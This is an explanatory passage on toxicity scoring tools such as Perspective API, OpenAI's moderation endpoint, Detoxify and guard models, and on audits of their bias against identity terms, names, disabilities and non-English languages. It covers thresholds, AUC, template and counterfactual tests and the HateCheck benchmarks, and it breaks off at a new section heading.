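# Toxicity scoring tools and audits of their bias on identity terms and dialects

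## What toxicity scoring tools return and who uses them

A toxicity scoring tool is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic. Newspapers and forums use these tools to sort or block comments. Social scientists use them to measure how rude online discussion has become, and developers of language models use them to clean training text and to check what their models write. The best-known one is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and will switch off on 31 December 2026. (An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

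These tools tend to give harmless text a high toxicity score when it contains an identity term, a word that names a social group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that Jigsaw's own early models gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they contained the word "gay". Researchers have since run many audits, systematic tests of whether scores rise when a text mentions a group or when its author writes in a dialect such as African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. They have also looked for hateful text that gets a low score. The harm from either error depends on what the tool returns and how its customer uses the score.

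### One comment through Perspective API

If a reader posts "You are an idiot" under a newspaper article, the newspaper's software can send the comment to Google's Perspective API with a list of the attributes it wants scored, such as insult or threat. According to Google's tutorial for programmers, *Get started with Perspective API*, the request needs only the text and the list of attributes. An optional flag makes Google delete the comment after returning the scores. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) studied the tool using interviews, documentation and public code. They found that it classifies each text without context, so the same words get the same score whether two friends are teasing each other or a stranger is picking a fight.

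Toxicity scoring tools return a list of scores, the main one being for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Critics dispute this definition. When Rieder and Skop wrote, six attributes had moved from experimental to regular use: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. Jigsaw now also lists sexually explicit content.

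Severe toxicity scores come from a model trained on comments that crowd workers had marked "very toxic". According to older documentation in *perspective package*, this makes the model much less sensitive to friendly swearing. Identity attack covers negative or hateful comments that target someone because of their identity, so it is the closest of these categories to what most people mean by hate speech.

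Jigsaw also built a group of attributes from 16 million comments that New York Times moderators had already reviewed. These attributes follow the newspaper's reasons for rejecting comments, and include "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and a catch-all, "likely to reject". Rieder and Skop learned in their interviews that other news outlets also use the catch-all, and so apply the New York Times's standards to their own comment sections.

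The toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, but it is easily misread as a measure of severity. To build the model, Jigsaw asked at least ten crowd workers to rate each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", then merged their ratings into one label. In an example from Jigsaw's developer documentation, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that eight people in ten find it toxic. A playground insult that everybody recognises could score 0.95, and a politely worded case for stripping a minority of its rights could score 0.4. This would not mean that the insult is worse.

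Even the eight-in-ten reading is unreliable, because it depends on how common toxic comments are. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that Jigsaw normalises its scores against a set of comments of which half are toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer in real comment sections. They made up 9.6% of the Wikipedia sample on which Dixon and colleagues tested their models. If a score of 0.8 meant exactly an 80% chance of toxicity on the half-toxic set, it would multiply the odds of toxicity by four. Applied to the Wikipedia odds of 9.6 to 90.4, that gives about a 30% chance that the comment is toxic.

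According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the published documentation omits. Abuse that appears later in a long comment therefore does not affect its score.

Perspective returns only a score. The customer chooses the score above which a text counts as toxic and decides what happens to texts above that threshold. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on for newspaper comment sections that warns the author and rejects the comment if its score exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default. ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options* covers a similar add-on for forums, where the owner chooses a threshold and whether to notify the author, send the comment to a moderation queue, or block it. The New York Times developed a program with Jigsaw that lets moderators sort comments by score and act on a whole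 range of them at once. Jigsaw also made Tune, a browser plug-in that lets readers set their own threshold and hide comments that score above it, while the comments stay online.

Jigsaw has advised against basing moderation decisions on the score alone. On Conversation AI, its early project page, the group behind the tool warns developers against automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". The default setting of the Coral add-on seems at odds with that warning. The head of Coral told Rieder and Skop that the company wanted AI to assist human moderators rather than replace them, and some newsrooms surely use the add-on that way. But Jigsaw cannot enforce its advice through an API, and a site with no moderators on duty can rely on the threshold alone.

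### From Wikipedia talk pages to 500 million requests a day

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. Rieder and Skop report that its Conversation AI group started the project after meeting women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and concluded from those meetings that abuse drives people out of conversations. The second half of the definition of toxicity still reflects that idea. The group took training text from the "talk pages" attached to Wikipedia articles, where editors argue with one another. Dixon and colleagues describe models trained on 127,820 talk-page comments, each labeled by human raters.

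*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) dates the tool's public release to February 2017. It handled only English at first, but Jigsaw now lists 18 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2021 Jigsaw announcement, report that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They say it spread because it was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and had Google's backing, and because once enough studies had used it, later ones needed it for comparison.

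Jigsaw intended Perspective for publishers. Coral alone served nearly 50 of them in 12 countries when Rieder and Skop wrote, including the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Language-model developers began using it later. In an interview for Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and to cut harmful text from training data.

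Academic uses fall into similar categories. Of the 241 papers in the survey by Hartmann and colleagues, 83 test the tool itself, 50 use it to measure online discussion, 61 use it to evaluate language models, and 29 use it to filter training text. The remaining 18 are critiques.

For a commercial product, Perspective has been fairly open. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed short standard documents reporting a model's performance for each group, used Jigsaw's public toxicity model as one of its two worked examples. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were (the people who label texts for training or testing a tool). Hartmann and colleagues criticize this omission, but they also caution that critics found so many problems with Perspective partly because they could examine so much of it, and that its closed competitors may be no better. The same caution applies to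 most of the audit literature.

The service is now in its last weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to progress in AI, which has reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and to the unit's move to other problems. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, users of its Perspective plug-in are advised to switch to a general language model.

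Researchers have a harder problem than forum owners, because nobody will be able to rescore a text to check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, and they also ask Jigsaw to publish the models.

### Other tools and what they return

OpenAI's moderation endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) is free and accepts text and images. It returns an overall yes-or-no field named "flagged" and, for each category of harm, a yes or no and a score. In its current guide, *Moderation*, OpenAI tells developers to start with the "flagged" field and to use the category results for logging, routing and human review. The endpoint has no toxicity category, and the nearest ones are hate and harassment. Chance and Chang (2026) observe in *Policy Over Purpose* that OpenAI publishes the definitions of these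 categories but not the score thresholds for flagging content.

OpenAI documents its moderation endpoint more fully than some critics suggest. Its technical reference, *Moderations*, lists a dated model version from September 2024 as well as "latest", so a researcher can at least request the same model twice. Hartmann and colleagues had objected that the endpoint offers only the "latest" name, behind which the company can change the model. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* covers training data, category definitions and evaluations, and reports better accuracy than the previous model across forty languages.

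Google also sells a text moderation service, separate from Perspective, through its cloud business. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* lists the "safety attributes" the service checks for in a document, including derogatory, violent and sexual content, insults and profanity. Another attribute, "Toxic", covers content that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". This is Jigsaw's definition without the clause about leaving a discussion, so high scores from the two products may not mean quite the same thing.

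Amazon Comprehend and Microsoft's Content Moderator (succeeded by Azure AI Content Safety) are paid services too. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested both alongside tools from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Jigsaw. They recorded prices of $0.0001 per 100 characters at Amazon, $0.0005 at Google Cloud and $0.40 per thousand calls at Microsoft. All five providers allow only black-box audits, in which the auditor sees just a system's inputs and outputs. Hartmann and colleagues ask providers to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds and to say more about what their tools cannot do.

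Unitary's *Detoxify endpoints* describes Detoxify as an open-source library that anyone can run, though the company also hosts it as a service. Researchers can keep a permanent copy of it, which they cannot do with Perspective. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, its makers explain that it contains three models, one for each of Jigsaw's public competitions on classifying comments.

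Users can access Detoxify independently of Jigsaw, but it was trained on Jigsaw's labels and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that it covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

Guard models work differently again. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a written policy, and Chance and Chang set out what three of them return:

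- Llama Guard 3, from Meta, answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names one of 14 hazard categories. Its hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race or national origin.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a text together with a policy and returns the probability that the text breaks the policy. It derives this number from how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as its answer.
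- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives three yes-or-no verdicts: whether a user's request is harmful, whether a model's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Its documentation sorts harms into 13 kinds, but the output does not reveal which kind led to a verdict.

Only ShieldGemma's output resembles a toxicity score, but it measures something different from Perspective's. Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic, whereas ShieldGemma estimates how likely the text is to violate a given policy, so its score for the same text can change when the policy does. Hartmann and colleagues see some advantage in this, because the operator can state what the model should look for, but also a drawback, because whoever writes the prompt now controls the definition. WildGuard was designed mainly for exchanges between people and language models, so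 a poor result on forum comments partly reflects its use outside that setting.

### Error rates, thresholds and AUC

These tools return different kinds of output, so auditors usually reduce each result to flagged or not flagged and count the mistakes. Eight invented comments can illustrate this method.

| Comment | Verdict of human readers | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot and everyone here knows it | toxic | 0.94 |
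| Gay people are disgusting | toxic | 0.91 |
| Shut up, nobody asked you | toxic | 0.78 |
| I am a gay man and I moved here in May | harmless | 0.74 |
| The gay choir sings on Friday | harmless | 0.55 |
| People like them should go back where they came from | toxic | 0.42 |
| I think the mayor is wrong about the buses | harmless | 0.12 |
| Thanks, that link answered my question | harmless | 0.03 |

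At a threshold of 0.7, the tool flags the top four comments, one of which is harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the tool flags, here one in four, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it fails to flag. This is also 25%, because the remark about going back, which contains no slur or open insult, scores only 0.42. Auditors call a high false positive rate over-flagging, especially when it affects one group, and a high false negative rate under-flagging.

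Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.8 the tool no longer flags any harmless comments, but it misses half of the toxic ones. At 0.4 it catches every toxic comment but flags half of the harmless ones. No threshold classifies all eight comments correctly, and the best choice depends on whether the site would rather remove a harmless comment or leave up a toxic one. Two audits of the same tool can therefore report very different error rates only because they used different thresholds.

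AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't require choosing a score threshold. For example, four toxic and four harmless comments make sixteen pairs. If the toxic comment scores higher in fourteen of them, the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. A tool that guessed at random would get 0.5, and one that scored every toxic text above every harmless one would get 1.

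Both lost pairs compare the remark about going back with a harmless comment that contains the word "gay". If the set is split by whether comments contain that word, the AUC is 1 in each group. Among the three comments with "gay", the toxic one has the highest score, and among the other five, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one. Yet the tool gives comments with "gay" higher scores than they deserve. Dixon and colleagues showed the same effect with simulated scores for comments about tall, average and short people. The AUC was 0.93 within each group but 0.79 for all the comments together. An auditor who computes AUC separately for each group can therefore miss a bias that raises all of one group's scores.

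### The same bias in different uses

At a threshold of 0.7, the invented tool flags one of the two harmless comments that contain "gay" and neither of the two that do not. Dixon and colleagues call such a gap unintended bias, meaning that the model performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. They treat this bias as a property of the model and use "fairness" for how people are affected when the model is used. The distinction matters because the same scores can affect people differently on different websites.

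A site that deletes every comment scoring above the threshold will delete the gay man's comment. Dixon and colleagues expect the harm to extend beyond him, because any subject in which the word naturally comes up becomes harder to discuss there.

On another site, moderators check every comment before publication and use the scores to decide which to check first. They check the gay man's comment fourth out of eight and the thanks for the link last. His comment appears sooner than it otherwise would, while people who never used the word wait longer. If the moderators instead release the whole batch together, the order doesn't affect when comments appear, and the bias may not harm the commenters at all.

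The result for the review queue depends on every comment having to wait for a person. Rieder and Skop describe another arrangement, in which a site publishes low-scoring comments immediately and holds the rest for review. With the same scores and a cut-off of 0.5, the site publishes the remark about the mayor and the thanks for the link immediately, but the people who wrote the two harmless comments containing "gay" have to wait for a moderator.

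## Tests with constructed sentences

An auditor can test whether a word raises a toxicity score by writing a harmless sentence, changing only that word and scoring both versions. Any difference in the score must come from the word. Most audits of this kind use templates, sentences with a gap for an identity term, because a single template gives a test case for every term on a list.

### Jigsaw's test of its own models

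Dixon and colleagues traced the high score of "I am a gay man" to the comments on which Jigsaw had trained its models. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, then 100,000 comments would include 500 with the word "gay", and about 288 of those (58%) would be toxic. A model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right about these comments more often than not, and it had few harmless examples from which to learn the difference between an insult and a plain mention. The same calculation gives a toxic share of about 38% for comments with "homosexual" and 9% for comments with "atheist", which is no higher than the average.

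To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms, including "lesbian", "Muslim", "deaf" and "Canadian", and put each into the same templates. Some templates are harmless, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". Others are toxic, such as "I hate all [term]". This gave them 77,000 sentences, or about 1,500 for each term, and half of the 77,000 are toxic.

The researchers added harmless text to the training data for the terms whose toxic share was furthest above average. They used 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing those terms, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average. They assumed that published encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5% of them. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they also balanced the toxic share within each band of comment length. To test whether any extra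 text would have helped, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times.

| Model | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences | Sum of gaps in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| With harmless passages containing identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

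The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from what the added text contained. Performance on ordinary comments barely fell. AUC on the templates rose only slightly, but it pools all 51 terms and can hide large errors on a few of them. The last column is more informative because it measures each term separately. For each term, Dixon and colleagues took the difference between the false positive rate on sentences with that term and the rate on all the template sentences, and added up the differences. Since 51 terms cannot produce a sum above 51, the totals presumably cover all ten copies of each model. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Pinned AUC, a variant of AUC they devised for comparing groups, also improved.

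So the remedy removed somewhat less than a third of the unevenness in false positives. It also relied on a handmade list of terms, and the test used the same list. The results therefore don't show whether the remedy would help with terms missing from the list.

### Counterfactual pairs

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues at Google (2018) compared toxicity scores within counterfactual pairs, which are two texts identical except for the identity term. Their model, trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

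A text usually has many possible partners, so Garg and colleagues average over them. If f(x) is the score of the original text and x′ stands for a version with a different term, then

gap(x) = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all versions x′.

The table gives example scores for five versions of one sentence. The first column of scores is from the original model, and the other two are from attempts to repair it.

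| Sentence | Original model | Model that cannot see which term it is | Model penalised for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

For "Some people are gay", the original model's score differs from the other four by 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, an average gap of 0.78. For "Some people are straight", the differences are 0.96, 0.26, 0.44 and 0.02, an average gap of 0.42. The second sentence has a large gap even though its own score is appropriately low. The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so it can show that a model is sensitive to identity terms, but an auditor has to look at the scores themselves to see which group the model disadvantages.

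Gaps on real text were much smaller than the 0.96 in Garg and colleagues' opening example. They took harmless comments of at most ten words or so from another internet forum and swapped the identity terms in them, using 35 terms. The average gap was 0.14, which is still enough to push a borderline comment over a threshold.

They tried three repairs. The first replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so that the model's input shows that a group is mentioned but not which one. The second adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged. The third adds a penalty to the training error. If J is the ordinary training error and g(x) is the model's raw output for comment x before conversion to a score between 0 and 1, training minimises J + λ·|g(x) − g(x′)|, summed over the comments, where x′ is one randomly swapped version of x. A larger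 λ puts more weight on giving both versions similar outputs.

The placeholder brought the gap on the 35 terms to exactly zero, and the penalty brought it to 0.002 at the highest λ. The swapped copies did little, leaving the gap at 0.127. Overall AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every version. But a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. The placeholder model scores "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag both harmless sentences. It closed the gap partly by raising the score of the sentence about straight people.

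The repairs also carried over poorly to other words, so the worry about terms missing from the list was justified, at least for these models. Garg and colleagues had kept 12 terms out of the training procedure. The original model's gap on those terms was 0.091. The placeholder reduced it only to 0.090, and the strongest penalty reduced it to 0.076. "Christian" was one of the 12, which is why the placeholder model scores it so differently from "Jewish".

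Hartmann and colleagues have since run swaps of this kind on five commercial services.

### Names and disabilities

A toxicity model's score can vary with the person named in a sentence, much as it can with the group named. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) found that a model they do not name gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90. The same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. The sentences express the same hostility, so the differences must come from the names.

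The researchers collected 1,000 ordinary comments from each of four sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment contained "he", "she" or a related pronoun, which they replaced with the names of controversial people, chosen by how often Wikipedia editors had changed their pages. On average, a comment's highest and lowest scores differed by 0.10 to 0.12. Some names raised scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. Names of politicians and actors tended to produce higher scores than names of musicians and athletes.

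The range of 0.10 is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical name. It compares the highest and lowest scores for each comment, and would grow if the researchers tried more names. They also picked controversial people because their names were more likely to show an effect. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, was only 0.02 to 0.03.

Small shifts in score can still change whether a comment is flagged. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the sentences that the model flagged before and after a name swap. Of all the sentences flagged at least once, between 10% and 40% were flagged only before or only after the swap, depending on the threshold. They describe this as 10–40% of toxic labels that could flip, which is a little too strong. Suppose a model flags 100 sentences before the swap and 100 after it, with 80 in common. Then 40 of the 120 sentences flagged at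 least once have changed label, or 33%, but only 20 of the original 100 have lost their toxic label. Low scores shifted more than high ones, as one would expect if a name matters most where little else signals toxicity.

Disability is a harder case because some words for it are rude. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) collected 56 English phrases for disabled people and sorted them into recommended and non-recommended phrases, using guidelines from three American organisations. The recommended phrases include "a blind person" and "a person with depression", and the others include "a sight-deficient person" and "an insane person". They then replaced "he" or "she" with each phrase in 1,000 sentences from Reddit and scored the results with Perspective. On average, the toxicity score rose by 0.007 for recommended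 phrases and 0.057 for the others.

A rise of 0.007 is hardly noticeable. Short sentences from the same study give a very different impression:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a person | 0.08 |
| I am a tall person | 0.03 |
| I am a blind person | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness | 0.62 |

In the table's short sentences, the word "deaf" adds 0.36 to the toxicity score, about fifty times the average effect of a recommended phrase in the Reddit sentences. Part of the difference arises because the Reddit figure is an average across kinds of disability, some of which had a clearly stronger effect than others. The short sentences also contain few other words that could affect the score, and the researchers chose them as illustrations. A reader who saw only the table would expect the tool to make many more mistakes than the Reddit test implies.

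Hutchinson and colleagues looked for a cause in comments that Jigsaw had released for one of its public competitions. Of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness, 21% were labeled toxic, compared with 8% of all the comments. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were strongly over-represented in the comments about mental illness. A model trained on this data may learn to associate mental illness with toxicity because the subject often appears in discussions of shootings, addiction and homelessness.

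The bias also appears in other models trained on Jigsaw's data. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) introduced a set of 1,126 constructed sentences and reported statistically significant bias in two toxicity models trained for Jigsaw's competitions. A later version, *Automated Ableism* (2023), covered two toxicity tools and four models that rate how positive or negative a text is.

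### When a swap changes the meaning

All these tests assume that swapping one term for another should not change the score. That is reasonable for "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", but not for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first of these is a common insult, so the two should score differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. Names raise the same problem, and Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to score differently. Some of the 0.057 rise for non-recommended disability phrases is also correct, because "an insane person" is ruder than "she". The 0.007 rise for recommended phrases is therefore the better measure of bias.

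Some swaps produce nonsense, as when a program replaces "straight" with "gay" and turns "a straight road" into "a gay road". Other swaps require changing more than one word. The natural counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", which a program that replaces single words cannot produce.

Garg and colleagues measured what a model loses if its makers ignore the difference. The model with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original model had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric partner. The same model correctly classified 20 comments that the original had got wrong, none of them asymmetric. So the identity term made the text toxic in about a third of the missed comments, and the other two thirds need another explanation.

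One way to avoid the problem is to swap identity terms only in harmless comments. Most harmless comments stay harmless when another group is named, although Garg and colleagues give "black power" and "white power" as an exception. A toxic comment, however, may depend on a stereotype about one group in particular. The restriction did not work in training. When they applied the penalty only to harmless comments, the model still learned to treat the identity terms as near-synonyms. Its gap on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029, and it could no longer tell asymmetric pairs apart either.

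Perspective is supposed to estimate how readers will react, and some readers may object to any mention of gay people. A higher score for the sentence about gay people could therefore accurately predict their prejudice. None of the three swap studies can rule this out, because none asked a panel of readers to rate both sentences in each pair. Readers' prejudice could account for part of a gap as small as 0.14, but it does not plausibly justify a score of 0.98 for "Some people are gay".

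### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known set of constructed sentences, deals with some of these problems by having people check every sentence. It tests whether a model can recognise hate speech, which the paper defines as abuse aimed at a protected group or at its members for belonging to it. It uses functional tests, an idea from software engineering, where a tester gives a program inputs chosen to exercise one ability and checks the output.

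Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities by reading earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems removed posts that quoted hateful remarks in order to condemn them, so the researchers included counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate. They narrowed an initial 59 abilities to 29 that they could test with short English texts whose correct label was not in dispute. They left out humour because people disagree too much about whether a joke is hateful.

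Eighteen of the tests consist of hateful sentences, and 11 consist of harmless sentences that resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labeled each of the 3,901 original cases, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label in 99.4%. The researchers removed the remaining 22 cases and every other sentence built from the same templates, which left 3,728. Dixon and colleagues had not checked the labels of their templates in this way.

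Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020. They used its identity attack attribute instead of its toxicity score, since that is closer to hate speech, and treated anything scoring 0.5 or more as flagged. Perspective correctly flagged 89.5% of the hateful cases but cleared only 48.2% of the harmless ones. In other words, its false positive rate was 51.8%. The errors were very unevenly spread over the harmless tests:

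| Harmless test | Example | Cases | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | "F*cking hell, what a day" | 100 | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]" | 126 | 84.1% |
| Positive mention of a group | "[group] are great" | 189 | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | a slur used in a friendly or proud sense | 81 | 28.4% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | 141 | 18.4% |
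| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 173 | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 133 | 3.8% |

By 2020, then, naming a group in a neutral sentence usually no longer triggered this attribute. It made errors when a group's name appeared close to hateful or emotional words, even when the rest of the sentence reversed their meaning. It cleared about five of the 133 sentences with negated hate. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models they tested rely partly on keywords and give too little weight to the surrounding words. Consistent with this, Perspective flagged all 51 reclaimed-slur cases that used the n-word or one of two forms of the f-word for gay men, but it cleared most of the other 30, which used milder terms.

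Two models that the researchers had trained on labeled tweets did worse on neutral mentions, correctly classifying 20.6% and 58.7% of them as not hateful. SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, classified every neutral and positive mention correctly because it flagged very little of anything. It caught only 9% of the hateful cases, but would have ranked first on a test made up only of harmless sentences.

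Perspective classified between 79.6% and 80.8% of the template cases correctly for each of the seven groups. Hartmann and colleagues describe this as the absence of systematic bias against particular groups, but Röttger and colleagues' figures establish only that accuracy was similar across groups. Accuracy combines both kinds of error. If the name of one group raised the scores of all sentences containing it, the tool would catch more hate against that group but also flag more harmless mentions of it, and the two effects could cancel out. Ruling this out would require the false positive rate for each group. Unlike Perspective, the model trained on one of the tweet collections got only 34.9% of the cases about women right, compared with at least 69% for every other group.

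Hartmann and colleagues also object that HateCheck did not cover dialects or implicit hate, meaning hateful text without slurs or open insults. They are right about dialects, but HateCheck does have one test of implicit hate. It contains 140 sentences, such as "[group] belong in a zoo", and Perspective flagged 85% of them. These sentences are fairly blunt, though, so a tool that catches them may still miss subtler ones.

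### HateCheck in other languages

Jigsaw itself commissioned the next version, *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), which has 36,582 cases in ten languages, including Arabic and Spanish. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research wrote the cases by freely adapting the English ones. They dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages.

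In February 2022, Perspective offered its identity attack attribute in only three of the ten languages: German, Italian and Portuguese. Röttger and colleagues reported its results as F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of texts of a given kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. In all three languages, as in English, Perspective did better on hateful cases than on harmless ones, scoring 84.2 and 47.6 in Portuguese, 84.1 and 54.9 in German, and 69.6 and 61.2 in Italian.

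To cover all ten languages, the researchers trained their own model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. It correctly labeled 81.4% of positive mentions of groups as non-hateful in Italian but only 40.0% in Hindi, for which it had no labeled training examples. In every language, it correctly labeled fewer than half of the sentences with negated hate.

The labels are less certain than those of the English set. At least two of three annotators disagreed with the official label for 0.7% of the Italian cases but for 21.2% of the French ones. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the disputed cases, concluded that annotators had mostly failed to follow the instructions, and kept the cases in the set. They may well be right, but when a model fails a French case, its answer may match that of most of the native speakers who read it.

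Later sets cover languages with less training data. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese to an earlier Singaporean set in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore. It tested general language models by instructing them to classify each sentence as hateful or not. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores between 80 and 89 in the eight languages, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored between 66 and 77. Like older classifiers, the models did worst on counter-speech and also had difficulty with negated hate.

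Ng and colleagues also left out reclaimed slurs. In 2026, Chance and Chang tested nine systems on these slurs and found that none reliably agreed with members of the communities concerned.

### From test sentences to real comments

Templates produce stilted sentences, and one template may not suit every group. Hostile comments about immigrants often concern crime, while those about trans people often concern sexuality, and a template such as "All [group] are stupid" covers neither. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) raised this objection in *GPT-HateCheck* and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to write new sentences for 24 of HateCheck's 29 tests. A second model discarded sentences that did not fit their test, which left 4,731.

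They then compared the two sets on HateBERT, a freely available hate speech classifier. On HateCheck, it gave hateful sentences an average score of 0.91 and harmless ones 0.63. On the new sentences, the averages were 0.77 and 0.36. HateCheck's templates therefore made this classifier's over-flagging look worse and its under-flagging look better than the more varied sentences did. On several tests of hateful text, HateBERT's accuracy was up to 30 points lower on the new set. It missed remarks such as "Do gays not see that their relationships are unnatural?", which contain no slur or swear word.

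The new sentences also have flaws. GPT-3.5 handled reclaimed slurs poorly. One of its attempts, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur, so it is much easier to classify correctly as non-toxic than the sentence it was meant to replace. Jin and colleagues also measured naturalness by how well another language model, GPT-2, could predict the text, which favours sentences written by a similar model. Still, the comparison shows that a change in style alone can shift both error rates considerably.

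OpenAI's moderation service is a more extreme example. In *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) matched 7,704 hateful and harmless texts to the 41 rules on hate speech that Facebook had published at the time. The service misjudged 1.1% of the HateCheck cases but 36.5% of the cases in their own test set. OpenAI may have used HateCheck in development, since it had been public for some time, or its sentences may have become easy for newer models. Röttger and colleagues had warned that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness.

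Zheng and colleagues chose harmless texts that closely resembled hateful ones, many from a collection that people had written to fool a classifier, so their figures also do not measure the error rate in ordinary use. On these texts, Perspective's false positive rate was between 50% and 74% at a threshold of 0.5, depending on how severe the related rule was. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowered the rate to between 35% and 55%, but Perspective then missed at least 60% of the hateful texts in every category.

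None of these sets is a fair sample of what people write. In the 77,000 sentences that Jigsaw generated, "gay" is as common as "Canadian" and half the sentences are toxic. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 of the Wikipedia comments would include about 212 harmless ones with the word "gay". Even if a model flagged every one, its false positive rate over all 90,400 harmless comments would rise by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The fault would barely affect the result of a general test, which is a good reason to use templates. But how much harm the fault does depends on the site. On a forum where a fifth of the harmless comments contain the word, the same model would flag at least a fifth of all harmless comments.

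## Tests with real comments that mention a group

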